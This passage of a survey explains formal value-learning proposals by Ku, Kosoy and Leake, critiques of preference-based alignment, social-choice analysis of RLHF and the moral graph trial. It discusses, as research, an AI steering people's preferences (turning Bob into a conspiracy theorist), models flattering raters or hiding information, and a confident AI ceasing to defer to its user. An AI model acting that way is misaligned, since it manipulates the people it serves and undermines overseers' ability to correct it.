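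Companies House listed the company as active in 2024. In autumn 2025 it launched a podcast, *Demystifying Technology*, in which Gorman discussed AI companions and the secrecy of technology companies. Its last known social media post, on 11 November 2025, was about OpenAI's spending. Armstrong continued to publish on value generalisation in 2026, but it is unclear whether the company was still developing or selling anything that year.

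## Who else tried to define human values mathematically?

While Aligned AI tested its ideas on small examples, three people working mainly outside universities tried to write a complete mathematical definition of the goal a powerful AI should have. June Ku published MetaEthical.AI in 2019, Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA in 2022, and Tamsin Leake developed QACI in 2022 and 2023. Armstrong's 2019 agenda described most of its steps in words, but Ku, Kosoy and Leake aimed for formulas or code. Their proposals define the goal but give no practical way to calculate it, so an AI would have to estimate it.

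### MetaEthical.AI

Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of the adults in it. The program then works out each person's values in four steps:

1. **Describe the brain as a decision-maker.** The program looks for a way to translate brain states into beliefs and preferences. The translation has to stay accurate over time. If the program lets the brain run for a moment and then translates its state, it must get the same result as if it had translated first and then worked out what someone with those beliefs and preferences would do next.
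2. **Choose the best description.** *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists the criteria. The description should be much shorter than a full account of the brain but explain as much of it as possible. It should also make the person's beliefs consistent and their actions suited to their goals.
3. **Work out what the thoughts are about.** The simplest thoughts refer to sensations. Others combine these using logic and causation, so a thought about a rabbit might refer to whatever causes certain sights and sounds.
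4. **Idealise the preferences.** The program simulates every way the person's mind might develop and combines the values they would end up with. A possible future counts for more if it better satisfies the person's own standards for deciding what to value.

Suppose the man who always takes a second helping thinks his tastes should serve his health. In one possible future, he thinks about his diet and comes to want less food. In another, a head injury makes him want more. Ku calls a change like the second a distortion because the man's own standards did not guide it. Ku therefore gives that future less weight.

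Behaviour alone cannot show what the man wants, but Ku's program also uses information about how his brain works. It assumes people are as rational as the evidence allows, which counts against the theory that he wants less food and always chooses the worst option. The theory that he wants to do exactly what he does fails because it is no shorter than a full description of his behaviour.

Ku does not specify what standards people have for their own values, but suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements agree. Ku's rule against distortion might not prevent the gradual drift in values that worried Armstrong, because each step could follow the person's own standards.

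Ku wrote the theory in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, partly so that a compiler could check it for errors. About 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests. Nobody can run the whole program, because it is meant for an infinitely powerful computer.

One reader expected the code to contain steps that nobody knows how to compute, such as finding the values of a person's "rational self". Ku replied that the only uncomputable part was Kolmogorov complexity, which an approximation could replace. The program defines everything else by how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, so an accurate simulation of the brain would be enough. Ku's reply defends the precision of the definition, but nobody can check whether the program's answers look like human values until it can be run.

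A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* objects that desires concern the outside world as well as the brain. The commenter argues that nobody can tell what a thermostat's switch is for without knowing whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku holds that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, while people can refer to outside things because they reason about what causes their sensations. On this view, someone who wants a warm room already has beliefs about what warms it, and the program can match those beliefs to its causal model. It is unclear whether Ku was still developing the theory in 2025 and 2026.

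### PreDCA

When Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, interviewed Kosoy, she was a research associate at MIRI with over 15 years' experience in software engineering. PreDCA stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI works out who could have influenced its creation, and then helps them:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, it works out which programs the universe is running. A mind counts as a program.
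2. It identifies which of these programs are agents and infers a utility function for each.
3. It looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently.
4. It discards the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This is meant to rule out false theories in which the AI lives in a simulation whose makers want to manipulate it.
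5. It combines the utility functions of the human precursors and pursues the result.

The first step uses a theory from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, developed for agents that are part of the universe they reason about. The theory represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different output from that program would make the universe look different. For example, if a computer is checking whether a huge number is prime, a different answer would change what appears on its screen.

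The precursors' programs were running before anyone switched the AI on, so the AI cannot make its goal easier to achieve by changing people's values. That was the danger with the riggable learning processes that Armstrong and colleagues described.

### How PreDCA scores an agent

A program gets a high score as an agent if it is good at achieving a simple goal. For a program G and a utility function U, the calculation starts with

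g(G | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as G, judged by U).

The score is g(G | U) − K(U), where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits. The AI considers a utility function more likely if it gives the program a higher score.

Suppose the man goes to ten dinners and takes a second helping every time. Someone who tossed a coin at each dinner would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same, so g is 10 bits if the man's goal is to eat more. If his goal is to eat less, every policy does at least as well as his, so g is 0. The values of K in the table are only for illustration.

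| Possible goal | g | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat more | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Eat less | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| No preference | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The three explanations no longer tie, because Kosoy assumes that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. That assumption gives the wrong answer if the man wants to eat less. But Kosoy's theory can also treat some of a person's thinking as behaviour, so the man's regrets about the food could count as evidence.

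A commenter noticed that a strange goal could score highest if the AI compares people with random policies. Suppose someone makes a million yes-or-no choices, and describing their brain exactly takes 100,000 bits. The chance that coin tosses would match every choice is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the goal "do exactly what this person does" scores 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 900,000. A sensible goal that the person pursues imperfectly might well score less.

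Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) includes versions of the measure that give more weight to simple policies. A program of about 100,000 bits can copy the person, so g can't be much more than 100,000 for any goal. The strange goal needs about 100,000 bits to describe, so its score falls to roughly zero.

Kosoy therefore rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that nobody can infer a utility function from behaviour alone. She conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour would determine its utility function almost uniquely. The conjecture turned out to be false as stated, though other versions might be true.

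Kosoy acknowledges that even a correct version would leave a problem. An AI could infer the exact utility function only of a perfect agent, whose actions nobody can improve on. With an imperfect agent, mistakes in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more capably. She suggests solving this by modeling the AI as having the person's goals but more computing power.

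### Kosoy's later revisions

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed the proposal physicalist superimitation, and she later changed the name to computational superimitation (COSI). Superimitation means pursuing another agent's goals much better than that agent does.

The revised version is designed for a single user. The AI starts in a room with this person, who can see everything it outputs, and it watches them through a camera. Each strongly affects what the other sees, and the AI uses this mutual influence to identify its user. It discards any hypothesis that contains no such user or more than one. Designers would have to make sure nothing else in the room counted as an agent.

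The revision also handles theories about simulations differently. PreDCA needed a way to sort precursors into humans, animals and other agents, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one. She now relies on a conjecture that two agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. If this is true, the AI will not believe in a simulation that its user would have reason to reject. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it covers only agents of the kind her theory describes, which Kosoy says may or may not include humans.

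For years, Kosoy considered the strongest objection to be the theory's monotonicity principle, which prevented an agent from placing negative value on the running of a program. If suffering is a kind of program, such an agent could not want less of it. Kosoy has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory, and a version of the theory without the principle appeared in April 2025.

Another objection is that an AI confident it knows its user's values may stop deferring to the user, as in the off-switch game. Kosoy accepts this, but she considers corrigibility too poorly defined to build a proposal around. She hopes better tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would reduce the danger.

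Kosoy was still doing this research in 2025 and 2026. She leads research at an organisation called CORAL and does the same research as a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. Much of her recent work is on the mathematics of learning and decision-making that COSI would need. In 2023, she described superimitation as an informal model and prioritised the underlying theory. She hopes CORAL will eventually build a superintelligence based on COSI, but only after much more theoretical work and tests on smaller models.

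### QACI

QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, was partly inspired by PreDCA. Leake found it hard to predict whether Kosoy's mathematics would pick out the part of a person's mind whose goals an AI should serve. In QACI, the person defines the goal themselves:

1. Before it does anything else, the AI sends a large file of random data to the person's computer. This file is called the question.
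2. The person spends a day thinking and sends back a file called the answer.
3. The AI then considers what the person would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as "What utility function represents human values?"
4. It uses this imagined answer as the next question. The chain continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase, followed by a goal written as formal mathematics.

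The real question can be meaningless because the AI uses it only as a piece of data to find and replace in its model of the world.

In a chain of 3,650 questions, the person would do ten years of work one day at a time. They would remember nothing from the earlier imagined days, so they would rely on the notes in each file. The AI would not need to simulate every day in detail if it could estimate the final answer some other way.

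QACI assumes that an AI should pursue whatever a person would write after enough thought, so it doesn't need to infer values from behaviour. Unlike Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, it depends on long reflection. The AI cannot get an easier goal by influencing the real person, because the exchange is over before the AI starts to act.

Mistakes can also build up over a long chain. If each day carried a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake that nobody later noticed, the chance of completing 3,650 days without one would be about 3%. The person could reduce this risk by asking for many separate chains and comparing their results.

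### How QACI locates the person

A mathematical goal cannot simply refer to "the person at that computer", because those words have no formal definition. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, locate everything through the files instead. They did this work at Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation. Their definition works roughly like this:

1. **Consider possible universes.** The definition covers every universe that a universal quantum computer could simulate, and gives more weight to simpler ones.
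2. **Find the right world.** It looks for worlds that contain a particular large collection of data, which might include a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code.
3. **Find the question.** It looks for a pair of programs. One splits the state of the world into the question file and everything else, and the other puts them back together.
4. **Change the question.** It puts a different file of the same length in place of the original.
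5. **Find the answer.** It follows the laws of physics forward from the changed world and looks for a file with a special signature.

For example, suppose the entire world is the string 10110010 and the question is its first four digits. The splitting program separates 1011 from 0010. If the new question is 0100, the joining program produces the world 01000010.

In a realistic world, many pairs of programs would appear to work by accident. The definition favours pairs that are simple and fast, and produce a changed world with much the same past as the original. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that the same pair would usually extract garbage from other worlds, but the correct matches would hopefully still stand out from the noise.

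The main danger is that the AI might find the wrong file. Another AI or a distant civilisation could make its own copy of the question and arrange an answer that served its interests. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by favouring the matches closest in time to the expected events. They also require the question to come before a second set of data, which the designers record just before launching the AI.

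The signature is meant to stop the search programs from fabricating answers. It must be easy for the designers to produce but too hard for even a superintelligent AI. Leake and Persson suggested that the designers could use a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary ones. They still worried about locating the wrong file, and were unsure whether linking the search more closely to the AI's own code would help.

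Wrong matches matter because the definition combines the answers from all the matches. In the formal version, each answer scores every action the AI could take. If the definition averaged these scores, one bad answer with extreme scores could outweigh many good ones. Leake and Persson suggest a bargaining rule as a possible alternative, because it would make it harder for one set of scores to threaten another.

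QACI covers only half of Orthogonal's plan, which also needs an AI that can take a formal goal and reliably pursue it. It is not clear whether anyone was still working on QACI in 2025 and 2026.

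## Are preferences the right thing to align AI with?

Most of these programs treat preferences as what an AI should learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preference as someone's comparison of one thing with another. Russell uses the word for anything a person might care about, including other people and the distant future, in his principle that a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.

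Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that Russell himself acknowledges several difficulties in *Human Compatible*. Preferences change, different people's preferences conflict, and some preferences are antisocial. An envious person, for example, might be pleased by a neighbour's bad luck, and a machine that served every preference equally would count this as a reason to cause it. Russell treats these as problems to solve within his approach, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider them reasons to change it. They call the approach preferentist and identify four claims behind it:

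1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To align an AI with one person is to make it satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. To align an AI with many people is to make it do the same for their combined preferences.

Most alignment methods rely on at least two of these claims.

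### What a preference leaves out

The evidence against the first claim includes the systematic mistakes that make values hard to infer from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as sensibly using limited time and brainpower. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. On this assumption, the man who always takes a second helping is unlikely to be perfectly self-defeating, because always finding the worst option would take as much planning as always finding the best. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong asked for, and it helps only if the learner is right about what limits people.

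A better model of mistakes would still produce only a list of preferences, without the reasons for them. Someone who picks one film over another may want beauty, comedy or distraction, and an AI that knows only the choice cannot tell what they would want from a concert. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which people judge the options by each of their values, weigh those judgements against each other where they can, and then choose.

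A reward function that scores only the present state of the world also cannot distinguish a kept promise from a lucky coincidence that leads to the same state. Designers can fix this by scoring whole histories, but then even more functions fit the same behaviour, which worsens the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

### Values that do not fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale on which to weigh them. They give the example of someone at severe risk of poverty in a democracy who could move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet still not consider them equally good.

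Suppose the new country also offers a slightly better-paid job. If staying and moving had been equally good, the extra pay would make moving the better choice. But the person may be just as torn as before. The scores in the table are illustrative.

| Option | Political freedom | Material security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Move | 1 | 8 |
| Move to the better-paid job | 1 | 8.1 |

No utility function fits this person's preferences. They prefer neither staying nor moving, so the function would have to give both the same number. Staying and moving to the better-paid job would also need the same number, for the same reason. Both moves would then have equal numbers, although the person clearly prefers the one with more pay.

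An AI could instead keep the two scores separate and rank one option above another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. The better-paid move then ranks above the ordinary move, and neither move ranks above or below staying.

A defender of assistance games might say that the person does have weights for freedom and security, and the assistant just doesn't know them yet. An assistant that is uncertain about the weights averages over them, which again gives each option a single number. If the average weight on each value is one half, staying is worth 5.5 and moving 4.5, so the assistant has a reason to steer the person towards staying. It may also keep asking questions to find weights that do not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer it to explain the options and leave the decision to the person.

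They accept that a single number works well for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip readily trade quality or comfort against price. Incommensurable values are mainly a problem for ambitious value learning, which has to cover the choices where people are least willing to make such trades.

### Does rationality require a utility function?

One argument for the second claim is that anyone without a complete ranking of their options can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose the person in the example has arranged to move to the better-paid job. They agree to swap this for staying, since they prefer neither. For the same reason, they then swap staying for the ordinary move, and so lose the extra pay for nothing in return.

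The philosopher Elliott Thornley's answer, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse, is that an agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. The person would then refuse to swap staying for the ordinary move, because they had already given up a better version of that move. They need not decide whether staying is better than moving. Armstrong's example of someone who keeps swapping desserts is different, because that person's preferences are circular. A person with incomplete preferences can avoid such circles and still have no utility function.

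Expected utility theory also predicts little by itself, since every kind of behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. It doesn't distinguish good aims from bad ones either, since a person can pursue cruelty with perfect consistency.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that incomplete preferences might even make an AI safer. An assistant might earn 10 points on a day when its user makes easy requests and 5 on a day when they make hard ones. If it maximises its total, it has a reason to persuade the user to make easy requests. An assistant with no preference between the two kinds of day could do its best on either without trying to change what the user asks for. They admit that it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale, and accept that an AI uncertain about its utility function might also avoid the problem.

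### When the AI can change what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), who include Russell, drop the assumption that the reward parameter θ never changes. Their model uses the rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which gives the probability that action a changes the state from s to s′ and the person's reward parameter from θ to θ′.

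In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially scores the content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores more of it at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his original views. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. Showing Bob the content for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that adds up his reactions as they happen will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

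Most people would side with the original Bob, but the numbers are no reason to, because the same numbers could fit a teacher who gets a reluctant child to love reading. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which preferences should count.

They compared eight objectives that an AI could have when preferences change:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
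|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI may change people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI can ignore all their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may prevent them from changing their mind |
| Natural shifts | The judgements they would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help them improve on these, and may still influence them badly |
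| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Often the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's, one step at a time | The AI may choose clickbait, and it cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of the person the AI could bring about | Often the AI can only do nothing |

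Serving someone's initial preferences can go wrong, though it may seem the safest choice because the AI gets no credit for satisfying new ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him one, even though his later self scores this at −10 at every step.

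The last objective in the table requires every version of the person to consider the AI's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and making Derek a poet. But the original Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so the AI can do nothing for the Bob who wants it.

Every objective either encouraged bad influence in some example or made the AI too cautious to be useful. The examples are simple and show only that each objective can fail, not how often it does. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every possible reward function and how each action would change it, so learning more about people would not remove the problem.

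Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods already resemble some of the objectives in the table. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time use something like real-time reward. Standard RLHF is similar to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and a model can do well by flattering them or hiding information. Matija Franklin and others had discussed preference change in 2022, but Carroll and colleagues say few researchers had tried to work out what an AI should optimise when preferences change.

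One possible reply is that reward functions could also score changes in a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model does not let people express such meta-preferences directly, and suggest adding them. Bob could then give a very low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. But after being influenced to become one, he might give the same change a high score, and the AI would still have to decide which score to use. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

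### Combining many people's preferences

The economist John Harsanyi provided the usual argument for the fourth claim. Suppose that every person maximises expected utility, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the AI also maximises expected utility. Suppose too that the AI prefers any option that everyone prefers. Harsanyi proved that the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum:

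U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The proof does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would be should consider each equally likely. But the units of a utility function are arbitrary, as they were in Armstrong's synthesis, so equal weights mean nothing until someone decides how to compare one person's units with another's.

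Adding preferences together also gives weight to some that may not deserve it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people sometimes want things that harm them, or want others to fail. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little, and an AI that satisfied their preferences would help keep them deprived. Considering only what people would want if they were rational and well informed does not solve this, because a rational, well-informed person can still be cruel.

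Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, would therefore align AI with moral principles. Since reasonable people disagree about morality, he looks for fair ways to choose the principles and discusses three:

- **Find principles that people already share.** People can support human rights for different religious or philosophical reasons. The right not to suffer violence has wide support but says little about which goals an AI should pursue. Rights to health care and education would give more guidance but have less support.
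- **Ask what people would choose if they did not know who they were.** Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and under some human control. They might also insist that it benefit the world's worst-off people most.
- **Combine people's views by a fair procedure.** This is the subject of social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of making collective decisions.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), again including Russell, argue for the last of these in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They show how much depends on the procedure with an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

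| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known methods produce three different winners:

- **Borda count.** Each first place earns 2 points and each second place earns 1. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- **Instant runoff.** C has the fewest first places and drops out. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
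- **Ranked pairs.** A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a circle, so the method drops the narrowest one, A's win over B. B comes first.

Developers who use RLHF choose between such methods whether they mean to or not. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard reward learning ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count if it has unlimited data and can give any answer any score. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and critics say it rewards blandness. Some developers first replace the raters' judgements of each pair with the majority's verdict, which produces a different voting rule that ranks each option by how many others it beats. Under that rule, all three options in the example would tie.

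The Borda count also has a weakness that matters for chatbots. Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a long one, so the short answer wins by 60 points to 40. If we add a near-copy of the long answer, which everyone ranks just below the original, the short answer gets 120 points but the original long answer gets 140 and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about length. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the result can depend on how many versions of each are in the data.

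People may also misreport their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 brings it down to 4, closer to what this rater wants. The median would remove this incentive, because it is 6 either way.

Assistance games have the same problem once they include more than one person, because the players no longer share a single reward. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) applied a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. If people's actions matter to them mainly through what the robot learns, any non-random method for choosing an outcome will sometimes give them a reason to act strategically, unless it allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide. In a simulation with two people, one of them did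 best by acting honestly when their tastes overlapped, but not when the other person wanted something completely different.

A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), with the same main title, proposes learning from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. For example, if neighbours plant their own gardens before a robot plants a shared one, they can exaggerate their love of roses only by planting more roses in their own gardens than they want. Fickinger and colleagues prove that people gain nothing by behaving strategically if their own results matter enough to them compared with what the robot does. In a vote between three people on three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when the votes also had direct consequences for the voters.

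This solution probably weakens as AI becomes more capable. If a robot could plant every garden in the country, people would care much less about the roses in their own garden than about what the robot learned.

### Standards for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold each AI to standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than try to satisfy combined preferences. They would have a self-driving car follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant should not be too sure of what its user wants, and should admit when a choice has no best answer, leave room for the user's values to develop, and refuse to harm other people.

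They illustrate the difference with a language model that can write copyrighted stories. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy using it, most may say yes, and adding up their answers favours releasing the model. But a standard that everyone affected could accept might give copyright holders a veto.

RLHF is already a little like aligning models with standards, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than say what they personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that developers are aligning models with standards but calling those standards preferences.

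They also think their proposal is more politically realistic. No company or government has much incentive to build an AI that serves everyone equally, but even selfish companies and governments can benefit from shared rules. If people cannot agree, they can often use separate AI systems, as long as these do little harm to others. Conitzer and colleagues discuss the same option but warn that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

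Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people have not reached an agreement, an AI could follow the norms they would have agreed on. It would then have to predict judgements that nobody has made, which is close to Armstrong's problem of extending values to new situations. A good assistant would also still need to learn what its user wants. Value learning is therefore still necessary, and standards for roles limit how an AI may use what it has learned. These standards are easiest to write for familiar roles and would be much harder to agree on for an AI that could reshape the whole economy.

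### Is the framework flexible or empty?

A defender of Russell's approach can answer most of these objections by putting more into θ. The reward can depend on what people said earlier, if promises matter, and include a large penalty for breaking norms, if those matter. When someone must choose between freedom and security, it can reward the assistant for explaining the options and letting the person decide. A role-based standard could also become a reward function that gives the highest score to whatever a good assistant would do.

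This defence works for any behaviour, because anything an AI could do fits some reward function. Knowing that a reward function could describe good behaviour therefore does not help anyone find out what good behaviour is. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that adding a person's preferences to the state of the world turns their model into an ordinary decision problem only after someone has chosen which of those preferences to serve.

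The extra flexibility also makes learning harder. If the world can be in ten states at each step, a reward function that scores one state at a time contains ten numbers, while one that scores every 20-step history separately contains 10²⁰. No amount of human behaviour would determine them all, so the designers would have to add assumptions about which histories have similar values.

Assistance games rest on substantive assumptions about people that could be false. The strongest objections are that people work out some of their preferences as they go, that an AI can change those preferences, and that several people seldom want exactly the same thing. Researchers can drop each assumption, as Russell and his colleagues have done, but they may then lose the results that depended on it. When there are several people, a person may no longer benefit from teaching the assistant honestly, and when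 preferences can change, the assistant may do better by changing them.

How much the framework captures about values therefore depends on what its designers put into it. Laidlaw and colleagues could easily define the goal of their Minecraft game because it was a fixed blueprint of a house. To define θ for human values, designers would have to decide whose judgement counts when people disagree with each other or with their own later selves, and assistance games provide no way to decide this.

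## What is a moral graph, and what did its trial show?

The moral graph is one attempt to let people who disagree decide for themselves which values an AI should follow. It records what many people care about in a given situation, and which of those values they consider wiser. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the method and a trial with 500 Americans. The three researchers developed the method at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, with funding from OpenAI, where Lowe worked for most of the project.

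### Values as ways of choosing

The definition of a value comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that someone uses to make choices and that matters to them for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects the kind of friendship the person wants.

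Klingefjord and colleagues describe a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice based on it. They call these objects of attention attentional policies. A values card has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of these policies. The table compares some familiar slogans with what people in the trial would pay attention to when advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

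| Slogan | What to pay attention to |
|---|---|
| "Freedom" | Whether the advice encourages her to make her own choice without pushing another agenda, and helps her find ways to act on it |
| "Tradition" | Whether the advice helps her find people with more wisdom and life experience, and see her life through the eyes of someone older |

The right-hand column shows much more clearly what a good answer would contain. People who reject each other's slogans could also accept both rows. A single word can also cover several values. Honesty might mean watching for doubts about their own evidence to one person, noticing how a listener could misunderstand them to another, and checking whether the words feel true as they say them to a third. Each becomes a separate card.

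People's values also change, and Taylor thought such a change could be a gain in understanding. The philosopher Ruth Chang adds that a more comprehensive value can show how to balance two others, such as when to put honesty before tact. Klingefjord and colleagues combine these ideas to define wisdom. A person considers one value wiser than another in some context if, once they had learned to choose by the first, they would no longer need the second.

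### From an interview to a graph

The method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has six steps:

1. **Interview.** A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks a participant how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It may also ask about a time when they lived by it, or about someone they admire for doing so.
2. **Draft a card.** The chatbot checks that the things the participant pays attention to matter to them in themselves. It then drafts a card, which the participant can revise.
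3. **Merge duplicates.** A language model compares the card with similar ones from other people. Two cards count as the same value if people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things. The participant then sees the existing card and says how well it fits.
4. **Compare values.** GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. They can answer yes, no or not sure.
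5. **Make links.** If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the graph gets a link from the first value to the second in that context.
6. **Rank the values.** An algorithm uses the links to pick the leading values for each context.

In one of the stories, a parent who used to care about instilling discipline realises that the point of discipline was to help the child achieve things and grow, and that curiosity can do this better. Participants agreed that the parent had become wiser. But they did not rank curiosity above or below a healthy family life, because moving between those two means caring about something different rather than understanding the same thing better. The graph can therefore leave two values unranked, unlike a utility function.

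### A three-card example

The cards and votes in this example are invented. Suppose that participants have written three cards about advising someone who has a hard decision to make. "Facts" is about what each option involves, "Listening" is about the person's hopes and fears, and "Thinking together" is about how the facts bear on those hopes and fears. Participants then judge three moves:

| Move | Became wiser | Did not, or not sure |
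|---|---|---|
| Facts → Listening | 27 | 3 |
| Facts → Thinking together | 9 | 6 |
| Listening → Thinking together | 12 | 8 |

If we counted the votes in favour of each card, Listening would win by 27 to 21. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It scores each card by the share of time that someone wandering from card to card along the links would spend there. Suppose each link is weighted by its votes in favour. When following a link from Facts, the wanderer goes to Listening 75% of the time and to Thinking together 25%. The only link from Listening leads to Thinking together. The wanderer also jumps to a random card 15% of the time, and whenever a card has no link out of it.

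The scores are 19% for Facts, 31% for Listening and 50% for Thinking together. Thinking together scores highest because participants judged it wiser than a card that already had strong support. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of holding a vote.

The last link decides the result, even though only 12 of 20 people supported it. Its weight doesn't affect the scores, because it is the only link out of Listening, but without it Listening would win. The rules for keeping links therefore matter a lot. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, describes stricter rules than a simple majority. The researchers dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too evenly spread.

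### The trial

The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. Half finished within about 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

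Klingefjord and colleagues judged the graph by six criteria:

| Criterion | What it means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It is clear which values apply where, and what they require | A sample conversation in which GPT-4 uses the cards to advise a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin |
| Generalisable | The values carry over to new situations | Participants chose 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own question, and 38.3% of those from the other two |
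| Scalable | The values get wiser as more people take part | A card common among women with direct experience of the abortion question rose in the ranking |
| Robust | Outsiders cannot easily steer the result | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else |
| Legitimate | The people affected accept the values and the process | 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% considered the result fair |
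| Auditable | People can inspect the values and trace where they came from | Anyone can follow a leading value back to the cards and votes behind it |

The sample conversation illustrates how the cards could work, but one of the researchers played the parent. The evidence on robustness comes from sincere people with strong opinions, not from anyone trying to manipulate the graph. The result for generalisability is ambiguous, because cards written about a riot that suit a question about homework equally well may be too broad to give much guidance on either. The researchers had also picked cards similar to each participant's own value, which made participants more likely to favour cards from other questions.

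The 89% figure comes from a question that showed each participant three of the 85 values: their own, one that others had judged wiser, and one that others had judged less wise. Participants then said whether their own value had ended up in a fair position. Their answers show that most people could accept a result in which their own value did not win, but not that they thought the whole graph was fair.

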